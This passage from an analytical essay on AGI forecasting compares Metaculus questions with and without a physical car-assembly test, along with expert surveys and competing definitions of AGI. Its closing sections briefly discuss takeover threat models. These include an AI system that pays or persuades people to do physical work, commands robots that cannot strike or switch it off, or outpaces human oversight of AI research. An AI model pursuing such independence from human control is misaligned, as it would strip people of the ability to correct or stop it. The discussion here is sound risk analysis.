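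None of these reasons for a late date involves hands or touch, and they all apply equally to the strong question. The weak question also requires a unified system, but its tests are easier to combine.

Opinion has changed about which of the weak question's four requirements is hardest. *On the Loebner Silver Prize (a Turing test)* (2023) argued that it was the Turing test, because that was the only adversarial one. By 2026, Mollick and others were naming the Atari game instead.

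### Did the gap follow robot news or chatbot news?

If robotics caused most of the gap, news about robots should have moved it, and news about chatbots should have moved it only by shifting the weak median. The record has four main movements:

| Period | Gap | What moved | Likely news |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2022 to July 2023 | 12 to 5.8 years | Strong median, nearly 9 years earlier | ChatGPT and GPT-4 |
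| July 2023 to early 2025 | 5.8 to 3.3 years | Strong median, 1.5 years earlier; weak median, 11 months later | Language models that reason at length, such as o1 |
| Early 2025 to October 2025 | 3.3 to 5.7 years | Strong median, over 3 years later | Lower hopes for household robots |
| October 2025 to the latest reading | 5.7 to 3.2 years | Strong median, over 2.5 years earlier | New robot models, and much better general models |

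The 2022 and 2023 changes clearly followed progress in language models. One of the tournament teams wrote in 2022 that the Metaculus date for AGI had moved 15 years earlier within months, and attributed this to GPT-3, LaMDA, DALL-E 2 and Stable Diffusion, which write text or draw pictures. The team mentioned robotics only as one item in a long list of fields where AI was advancing.

The strong median moved more than three times as far as the weak one. It should have stayed where it was if forecasters believed that the car-assembly requirement would be the last one met and that chatbots couldn't help with it. Perhaps they thought better language models would soon control robots, but it seems more likely that many of them were updating a general picture of AGI without considering each requirement separately.

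The two later swings fit robotics better. On the household robot market, traders' odds of success before 2030 fell from 67% in January 2025 to 49% that December. Over much the same period, the strong median moved to a date more than three years later. Metaculus forecasters' probability that a general-purpose robot able to learn new jobs from videos and costing less than $20,000 will be commercially available before 2030 then rose from 45% in autumn 2025 to 74% in July 2026. The strong median moved earlier again, and two-thirds of that movement came after the end of March, around when the April robot models came out.

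The timing supports some role for robotics since 2025, but two swings aren't enough to separate the effect of robot news from everything else that happened in the same months. Forecasters on the cheap robot question gave falling Chinese prices as one of their main reasons, and their number grew from 72 to 112, so new people may account for part of the rise. The LEGO median slipped by only six months during 2025, which is hard to reconcile with a three-year loss of confidence in robot hands. General models also improved so much in 2026 that anyone forecasting plain "AGI" would have moved their date earlier too. The weak median would not show this, because better reasoning doesn't help much with a question that can't resolve until someone gets an AI to play an Atari game.

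### A range for the robotics share

The most useful number is how much earlier the strong question's median would be without the car-assembly requirement. Estimating it requires a forecast date for the remaining requirements, and the long adversarial Turing test is the best stand-in. But the latest available reading for that test is from October 2025, when the gap between the weak and strong forecasts was 5.7 years. The latest gap is 3.2 years, so the answer depends on how the Turing test forecast has changed since then.

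The Turing test forecast may have moved in step with the strong question, whose median went from 7.6 years ahead to 4.3. Shrinking the Turing test's 3.5 years in the same proportion gives about 2 years, or mid-2028. The forecast may also not have moved, or it may have moved later because of the doubts about staging on Manifold. Even without the car requirement, the strong question would probably resolve somewhat after the Turing test, because someone would still have to run APPS and show that one system can do everything. The last column assumes half a year for this.

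| Turing test median since October 2025 | Date now | Years saved by dropping the car | With half a year for the other clauses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moved in step with the strong question | mid-2028 | 2.3 (about 70% of the gap) | 1.8 (about 55%) |
| Did not move | May 2029 | 1.5 (about 45%) | 1.0 (about 30%) |
| Moved a year later | May 2030 | 0.5 (about 15%) | 0 |

The bottom row is the least likely. Since October 2025, Metaculus's forecasters have moved their date for the strong question, which includes a test of this kind, more than two and a half years earlier, and it would be odd if they had become more pessimistic about the test itself. The top row may overstate the share due to robotics, because part of that shift was probably about robots and would not have carried over to a conversation test. The robotics clause therefore plausibly accounts for about one to two years of the current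 3.2-year gap, or roughly a third to two-thirds, with about half as the best guess.

Averaging over the order in which the clauses are added gives a higher figure, because it also assigns robotics part of the overlap between the two delays. If the personal computer forecast stands in for one about the car, adding the robotics clause to the weak tests would move their median from September 2027 to at least August 2030, a delay of about 2.9 years. Averaging that with the 1.5 years from the middle row gives 2.2 years, or about 70% of the gap.

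The true share could fall outside the range. If many forecasters answer the question's title and ignore its tests, removing the car requirement would barely change their dates, and robotics would account for less than a third of the actual gap, whatever robots can do. The 175 people who forecast the Turing test may also be more optimistic than the 1,900 who answered the strong question, which would make the car look more important than it is. The share could instead be well above two-thirds if better general models pass the Turing test soon after someone stages it, but robots can't handle the fuel lines and 3 mm screws until the 2030s. The estimate is most sensitive to the Turing test date, since moving that date by a year changes the robotics share by about 31 percentage points.

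## Should an AGI question include physical work, and what changes when it does?

The forecasts of the separate parts all come from Metaculus and Manifold, whose users are probably similar. AI researchers have answered similar questions in surveys since 2016, including one about robots that build things from instructions. The dates they predicted have not held up well, but their answers show how people treat physical work when they forecast AGI, and how much the wording of a question can change a forecast.

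### What AI researchers expected of robots

Grace, Salvatier and colleagues (2017), in *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?*, surveyed 352 researchers who had published at two leading machine learning conferences. The researchers estimated when AI would reach 32 milestones. One was to "physically assemble any LEGO set" from the pieces and instructions, without specialised robot hardware. Each milestone went to a random few dozen people, 35 in the case of LEGO. These are some of the results:

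| Milestone | Needs a robot | Years until a 50% chance, from 2016 |
|---|---|---|
| Fold laundry as well and as fast as a clothing store employee | Yes | 5.6 |
| Write simple Python programs, such as a sorting routine | No | 8.2 |
| Assemble any LEGO set | Yes | 8.4 |
| Write a good high-school history essay | No | 9.6 |
| Beat the fastest runners over 5 km on two legs | Yes | 11.8 |
| Match the best entrants in the Putnam mathematics contest | No | 33.8 |
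| Prove theorems that top journals would publish | No | 43.4 |

The researchers expected a robot that could build any LEGO set about a year before a program that could write a good history essay, and 25 years before one that could match the best undergraduate mathematicians. But Scott Alexander, in *Through a Glass Darkly*, dates the Python milestone to 2021 and the essay to 2023, and robots had reached neither the laundry nor the LEGO milestone when he wrote.

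In *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024), an October 2023 survey of 2,778 researchers, respondents again expected AI to do a physical job sooner than a mathematical one. They expected AI to need 17 years to wire a new house without human help and 27 years to solve a famous open problem in mathematics, such as a Millennium Prize problem. None of the robots in the 2026 results comes close to wiring a house.

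The LEGO forecast has hardly changed. The researchers' date was 2026 in the 2016 survey and 2027 in the 2022 one, by Alexander's method of taking medians. A separate 2019 survey, *Forecasting AI Progress*, found somewhat more optimism about LEGO than in 2016. The 2023 respondents still gave it at least an even chance within ten years. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues), the 2025 journal version of that survey's paper, found no significant change in the LEGO or laundry forecasts between 2022 and 2023. Over the same period, which included ChatGPT's release, the forecast date for machines doing every task moved 13 years earlier.

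After ChatGPT, researchers' forecast for a two-legged running robot moved earlier by a few years, while their forecast for publishable mathematics was among those that didn't change significantly. This suggests that ChatGPT didn't simply make them more optimistic about thinking tasks and leave their view of robots unchanged.

Alexander suspects that forecasts of AI milestones stay a few years ahead because researchers give medium-hard tasks five to ten years whenever somebody asks. He compares this to Platt's Law, which holds that forecasters always place transformative AI about 30 years away because that distance sounds sensible whatever the date. In the 2022 survey, he found a correlation of only 0.1 to 0.2 between the order in which researchers expected AI to reach the milestones and the actual order.

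The survey dates are therefore weak evidence about when a robot will build the model Ferrari, but they may be better evidence about why the strong question requires it. When Barnett opened that question in 2020, the best-known survey of experts had predicted assembly from instructions within the decade and top-level mathematics after 2050. Building a model car would have looked like one of the nearer goals, and an odd choice for anyone who wanted to push the date back.

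### All tasks and all occupations

The same surveys contain a gap between two forecasts that is far larger than the one on Metaculus. Researchers estimated when "high-level machine intelligence" would be feasible, meaning that unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. They also estimated when "full automation of labor" would be, meaning that for any occupation, people could build machines that do it better and more cheaply. These are the dates for a 50% chance:

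| Survey | High-level machine intelligence | Full automation of labor | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | 2138 | 77 years |
| 2022 | 2060 | 2164 | 104 years |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 years |

Both definitions include physical work, since "every task" covers plumbing as much as "any occupation" does, so the gap between the two dates can't be read as the difference between desk work and manual work. An occupation is more or less a bundle of tasks, so a machine that could do every task should be able to do every job. If respondents had followed the wording, the two dates would have been close together.

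In the 2024 preprint, Grace and colleagues suggest that some respondents may have pictured physical manipulation when they thought about occupations but not when they thought about tasks. The corresponding passage in the journal version omits this idea. If it were right, robotics would explain part of the difference between the occupation and task forecasts, because of what respondents imagined rather than what the question required.

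Other survey answers count against the idea that respondents saw dexterity as the last obstacle to full automation. Before giving a date for full automation, respondents named an occupation they thought would be among the last to be automated. In 2023 the most common answers were in computing and mathematics (91), followed by science (77), healthcare (56), management (49) and the arts and media (39). Apart from some of the healthcare jobs, hardly any of these are manual. In 2016, researchers also expected AI to replace surgeons well before AI researchers, in roughly 30 to 45 years compared with 80 to 125, depending on where the respondents had studied.

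The two questions also differed in ways unrelated to robots. Only the first told people to assume that science continues without major disruption, and only the second came after questions about particular jobs, which may have made respondents think about difficulties. AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023) explains that some participants got one question and some the other, so nobody had to reconcile the two dates.

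Some respondents may also have considered adoption. A recent review, *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), explains the later date by saying that full automation requires economic deployment as well as capability, although the survey told respondents to "think feasibility, not adoption". If a careful review can contain this misreading, many busy researchers probably made it too.

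The form of the answer also affected the forecasts, even though the definition was identical. Half the respondents named the year by which machine intelligence would reach a given probability, and the other half gave the probability for a given year. The first group's forecasts reached a 50% chance after 17 years, and the second group's after 34 years.

Alexander compares this to a 2010 poll in which more Americans supported letting "gays" serve in the military than supported letting "homosexuals" serve. People without a settled view form one on the spot, and small cues influence it.

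The Metaculus gap is only 3.2 years, compared with 69 in the researcher survey, so even a small wording effect could matter. But wording probably moves Metaculus forecasters much less than it moved researchers filling in a 16-minute survey, because the forecasters choose which questions to answer, can look at the other question's curve, and earn scores. It surely still moves them a little. Alexander describes the strong question as one in which the AI has to "assemble a Lego set". The slip is harmless in his essay, but it suggests that even attentive readers remember the clause only roughly and forget details such as the screws and fuel lines.

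### Definitions with a body and without one

People who define AGI disagree about whether it needs a body. In 2025, Dan Hendrycks, who helped create the MMLU and APPS benchmarks, and many co-authors proposed defining AGI as AI that matches the cognitive range and skill of a well-educated adult, not counting motor skills. Shane Legg, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, uses "minimal AGI" for a system that can do the kinds of cognitive things people typically can.

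By contrast, the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak suggested a physical test in which a machine goes into an unfamiliar house and makes a cup of coffee. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus extended the idea to working as a competent cook in any kitchen, which he didn't expect AI to manage by 2029. Both tests are probably harder than assembling the Ferrari model in one respect, because the robot can't rehearse in a kitchen it has never seen, but easier in another, because making coffee takes less precision than fitting a 3 mm screw.

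Earlier expert surveys also included physical work, though less strictly. Grace and colleagues adapted their 2016 wording from an older definition that required a machine only to match an ordinary person in most jobs. They extended the requirement to every task, and noted that the older, easier definition should produce earlier forecasts.

Setting the available forecasts side by side shows how little the body explains once the forecasters change:

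| Forecast | Physical work required | Date of a 50% chance |
|---|---|---|
| Metaculus, weak question, mid-2026 | None | September 2027 |
| Metaculus, long adversarial Turing test, October 2025 | None | May 2029 |
| Forecasters surveyed about AI progress in 2025, high-level machine intelligence | Every task | 2030 |
| Metaculus, strong question, mid-2026 | One model car | November 2030 |
| Samotsvety, January 2023 | None | Around 2040 |
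| AI researchers, high-level machine intelligence, October 2023 | Every task | 2047 |
| AI researchers, full automation of labor, October 2023 | Every occupation | 2116 |

The third row comes from Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress*, which describes its forecasters, with some simplification, as junior AI professionals. Half of them expected machines to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2030, and 90% expected it by 2040. Epoch AI says this definition "seemingly" includes robotics. Their date for machines that can do everything, including physical work such as plumbing, is about the same as the Metaculus date for a machine that can build one toy car. Either they are far more optimistic than Metaculus users, or many of them weren't thinking about physical work.

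Metaculus is the only source whose forecasts fall in the expected order, with those that require no physical work coming first. Across groups, who was asked and when they were asked matter more than any other difference, as in the comparison between the 2022 tournament and Metaculus. The surveys therefore can't show how many years a physical requirement adds, and subtracting one group's forecast of a purely cognitive test from another group's forecast of AGI doesn't isolate the effect of robotics.

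Grace and colleagues cite an older comparison that does hold the wording fixed, a 2017 survey in which Toby Walsh put nearly the same question about machines doing every task to roboticists and AI experts. The median was 2065 for roboticists and 2061 for AI experts. The roboticists, who knew most about the physical side, were four years more pessimistic, which is a small difference for a date more than 40 years away.

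People also disagree about whether the Metaculus criteria are too easy or too hard. The software designer Andy Matuschak writes in his notes that GPT-4 was already "a weak, slow, amnesiac AGI", and he thinks one set of the criteria, apparently the strong question's, describes something more like a weak superintelligence. Most traders on the small Manifold market mentioned earlier expect that the system that resolves the strong question won't really be AGI. Both views are reasonable, because no human could pass all four of Barnett's tests, yet a machine could pass them and still be very bad at most jobs.

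### Arguments for leaving the car out

The main argument against a physical test is that AI could transform society without passing one. A system that could do the work of lawyers, programmers, accountants and scientists would change the economy enormously even if it couldn't do physical work. If such a system arrived in 2028 and a robot first built the model Ferrari in 2031, the strong question would stay open for three years while the economy was already changing. Anyone who had used that question to plan a career or a budget would have planned for too late a date.

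This is a good argument, but dropping the car would not turn the strong question into a forecast of automated office work. The remaining tests are all short. An APPS problem takes minutes and the Turing test takes two hours, while an office job involves finishing projects that last months and remembering what clients said along the way. 80,000 Hours called the question too strict because it requires a robot, which removing the car would fix, but also too lenient because it doesn't test long projects or new scientific ideas.

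The other common objection is that one staged build proves little about general ability. How little depends on the wording, and some made-up numbers show why. Suppose there is a 20% chance that a company's robot is a good general assembler, and an 80% chance that it has only rehearsed. A general robot would finish the car on camera 80% of the time. A rehearsed one, given enough kits and attempts, might manage it 50% of the time. After a successful video, the chance that the robot is general has risen only to:

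(0.2 × 0.8) ÷ (0.2 × 0.8 + 0.8 × 0.5) = 29%

If the judges instead hand over a kit the company has never seen, and a rehearsed robot would finish it only 2% of the time, the same calculation gives 91%. A surprise kit is therefore far better evidence than a famous one. The researchers' LEGO milestone has this advantage because it covers "any" set. It also bars specialised hardware, whereas Barnett lets developers choose whatever arms suit the job.

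Defenders of the question reply that the unified-system rule serves the same purpose as the surprise kit, because a system that also passes the MMLU, APPS and Turing tests can hardly be a robot that does only one task. Critics answer that a developer could take a large language model and train it further on exactly the four tests. The result would be a single network that could describe what it was doing, with no guarantee of any skill outside those tests. This is possible in principle, and the critics are right that the rule permits it, but the risk that a company will do it looks small. It would be an expensive stunt, and nobody seems to have tried the equivalent for the weak question, where a model with some extra practice at *Montezuma's Revenge* might already be enough.

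Some people who think AGI is far off cite clumsy robots as evidence. Critics object that this has no bearing on how soon AI could write better AI software or design a virus. The objection seems correct about risk from purely digital systems, but it is no reason to remove the car-assembly task from a question about general ability.

### Arguments for keeping it

Much of the world's work is physical, so a forecast of machines that can do what people do has to cover nurses, electricians and cooks. A question without any physical test could resolve while all of them still had secure jobs. Critics are right that assembling a model car is a strange stand-in for nursing, and the survey's house-wiring milestone would be a better one. The robot gets a one-sentence description of the task and whatever information a human electrician would get about the house, then has to work without further help.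 Wiring a house is useful in itself, and the work varies from house to house, so it is hard to stage with a rehearsed sequence.

Barnett's wording partly answers the objection that requiring physical work confuses intelligence with having hands, because the phrase "appropriate actuators" assumes the system has suitable hardware and leaves only the question of whether it can control it. People use much of their brains to control their bodies, and a watchmaker's skill depends on more than fingers. If "general" means as broad as a human mind, leaving out motor control needs defending too.

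An AI system that can't act physically also depends on people to run its power stations, mine its copper and repair the machines that make its chips, which limits how far it could grow without their cooperation. Cotra and Lee disagreed about this. The usual reply is that a capable system could pay or persuade people to do the physical work, as company directors do. But people can go on strike or switch the system off, and robots under its control presumably wouldn't. The physical test therefore measures a real difference in power, though assembling one model car requires very few of the skills needed to run a copper mine.

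Physical work may also test reliability better than software tasks do. A chatbot's user can ask again after a mistake, but a robot's mistake may crack a part or strip a screw. Slow progress in robotics may therefore reveal a general weakness in AI that is hidden in software tasks, where mistakes are easier to fix. The Ferrari build seems well suited to exposing that weakness because it has hundreds of steps and uses glue, but the clause loses most of this advantage by requiring only one success. Requiring, say, four good builds out of five would test reliability properly. It would also push the date back, though the robotics results so far are not enough to estimate well by how much.

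### Which question suits which reader

The robotics clause is mostly irrelevant to someone who wants to know when AI will be able to do office work. Neither Metaculus question fits well, because the weak one may stay open until somebody has an AI play an Atari game, and the strong one may stay open until a robot can do the required physical work. The forecast for the long adversarial Turing test is closer, because two hours of hostile questions would test much of what a remote colleague has to do, though not work that lasts for weeks. A question about when AI will complete month-long projects to a client's satisfaction would be better than all three.

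A forecast of when AI could do all work needs physical tests, and assembling the Ferrari kit is too narrow a test. The strong question's median is best treated as an early date, since a robot that can build one kit in a laboratory may come years before one that can work on a building site. The forecast for a robot that can change a baby was about eight years later than the strong question's at the time, and that task involves the unpredictable surroundings that most manual workers deal with. The surveys' definitions of machine intelligence and full automation cover the right range of work, but they can't be used for planning because their forecasts are 69 years apart when they ought to be the same.

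Whether a robotics requirement suits readers worried about catastrophe depends on which catastrophe they fear. If they fear a system that speeds up AI research until people lose track of it, or one that helps someone make a weapon, the dangerous abilities are mostly digital, and requiring robotics would delay the warning. The surveys' milestones for carrying out a machine learning study and writing the paper, or for finding and patching a security flaw in widely used software, are more relevant signs for these readers. A question that resolves only when the dangerous ability exists may resolve too late for anyone to act, so an early, imperfect sign is more useful here than an exact one.

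If the fear is instead that AI systems could do without people altogether, physical ability matters most. The strong question then includes the right kind of requirement but sets it much too low. A robot that built the model Ferrari would show that software can guide a pair of arms through a long and delicate job, but it would give very little evidence about whether machines could keep a power grid running or build more machines.
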